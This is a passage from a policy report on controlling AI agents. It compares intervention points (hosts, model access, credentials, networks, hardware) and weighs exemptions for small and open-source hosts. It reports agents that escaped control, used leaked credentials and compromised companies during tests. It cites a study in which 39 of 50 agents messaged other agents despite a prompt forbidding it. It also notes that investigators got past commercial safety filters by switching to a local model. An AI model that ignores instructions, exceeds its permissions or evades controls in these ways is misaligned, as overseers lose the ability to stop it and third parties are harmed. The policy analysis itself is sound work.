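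A duty that applied only to hosts sold to customers would not have covered this test, because OpenAI used the host internally. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) similarly says that AI companies' voluntary agreements to show the US government new models before release wouldn't stop a model that is still in testing. The AI Incident Database lists two similar incidents involving Anthropic, both dated 30 July, in which its models reportedly compromised real companies during security tests.

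### Other places to intervene

| Place | What someone there can see | What they can stop | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent host | The model's requests, the tool calls and the results | One action or one agent | Agents on other hosts |
| Model access | Prompts and replies, if the provider runs the model | One account, or everyone who uses the model | Open-weight models on private computers |
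| Credentials | When and where someone uses a particular key | Everything that depends on that key | Actions that use another key or need none |
| Tool or service | The requests that reach it | Any of those requests, whatever host sent them | Actions elsewhere, such as deleting a local file |
| Network | Addresses and amounts of traffic, but usually not the content | A machine's connections | Work inside the machine, and traffic by another route |
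| Computing hardware | Which machines are busy and who rents them | Everything on a machine | Differences between a harmful agent and its neighbours |

Of these places, only the service under attack can refuse a criminal's agent without first learning anything about it, as Hugging Face did. But relying on services means each one needs its own defences, and few could respond as well as Hugging Face. Services are also poorly placed to catch accidents. The payment company can't tell that a valid request for $640 should have been for $64, whereas a check at the host can compare the request with the original order.

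Limiting an agent's credentials is the simplest control for many accidents. If the shop gives its agent a key that can look up orders but not delete them, the agent can't delete an order with that key, even by mistake. This works only for keys that the shop issues, and in July the agents found other people's credentials on the public internet.

Controls on model access can also hinder people trying to stop an attack. When Hugging Face's investigators sent the attackers' commands to commercial models for analysis, safety filters blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The investigators switched to an open-weight model on their own computers, an option attackers also have.

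Network controls are useful partly because agents don't always follow written instructions. Wang and colleagues recreated the part of the July incident when agents with impossible tasks began asking one another for help on a shared message board. When the prompt forbade messages to other agents, 39 of the 50 agents that couldn't finish their task still posted. Wang and colleagues conclude that companies should keep shared services out of test environments.

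Hardware controls are the least selective of these measures, because switching off a rented server would stop a criminal's agent but also any other customer's work on the same machine. The owner of a data centre usually can't tell which program is the agent, so somebody else has to identify the right machine first. A criminal who owns the computer avoids this control as well.

The best place to act therefore varies with the incident. Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues at CSET note that restricting access may be enough when somebody misuses a commercial model, but that an escaped agent may require several broader measures at once. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from July and recommends overlapping controls that don't depend on one another. A host interface would be useful against accidents because it can stop one action without interrupting the rest of a company's work, but other controls matter more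 against criminals and escaped agents.

### Small and open-source hosts

There are good reasons to exempt small vendors and free projects. A small vendor would pay nearly as much for testing as a large one, and volunteers who give a host away may have no money for it. If the law made these volunteers liable for every copy, some would stop publishing. Requiring the interface in free projects would also bring less benefit than requiring it in closed products, since users can remove it.

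But an exemption would leave accidents like the deletion of the 200 emails outside the requirement. It would also let businesses avoid the law. The shop could save money by moving its refund agent to an exempt host, where the agent could still send $640 to the wrong customer.

The size of a host's developer is a poor measure of the damage an agent can do. Gardhouse and colleagues raise this objection to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which place their main duties on large developers and may miss highly capable agents from smaller firms. They recommend looking at an agent's tools and permissions, and at the laws that already govern those tools, such as contract law and financial regulation.

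Applied to hosts, this advice would make the duty depend on use:

| Deployment | Rule based on the vendor's size | Rule based on use |
|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist sorts personal photos with a free host | Exempt | Exempt |
| A shop issues refunds through a free host | Exempt | Covered |
| A hospital pages doctors through a start-up's host | Exempt | Covered |
| A retailer answers product questions through a large vendor's host, with no power to change anything | Covered | Exempt |

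A rule based on use would place the main duty on the deploying organisation. For example, it could apply to any business whose agent can spend more than $1,000 a day, delete customers' records or delay medical care. Such a business could still choose a free host, but it would have to make sure that the host had a working interface. It might not need to build the interface itself, because a volunteer or a security company could write an adapter for everyone who used that host, much as bar-capsule did for three existing products.

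Commercial vendors would still need a duty of their own, since a shop that uses a closed product can't add a pause command to it. The law could give small vendors more time to comply and let them use a free test suite. A permanent exemption would be easier to justify for developers who neither sell their host nor run it for customers.

Rules based on use have problems too, because an agent's use can change in an afternoon. If a shop's agent only answers questions on Monday and gets a refund tool on Tuesday, the duty begins on Tuesday. The rule should also depend on what the agent's credentials allow, not just on the names of its tools, because an agent with a general command line can do almost anything its credentials permit.

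Regulators would also have far more businesses to check, since many more organisations use agents than make hosts. Payment companies could do some of this work. Before giving a business a key that lets an agent move money, a payment company could require the business to show that it can pause the agent during a test refund. A hobbyist who connected an agent to customers' payments would have to pass this test, but not one who used the same host only to sort photos.
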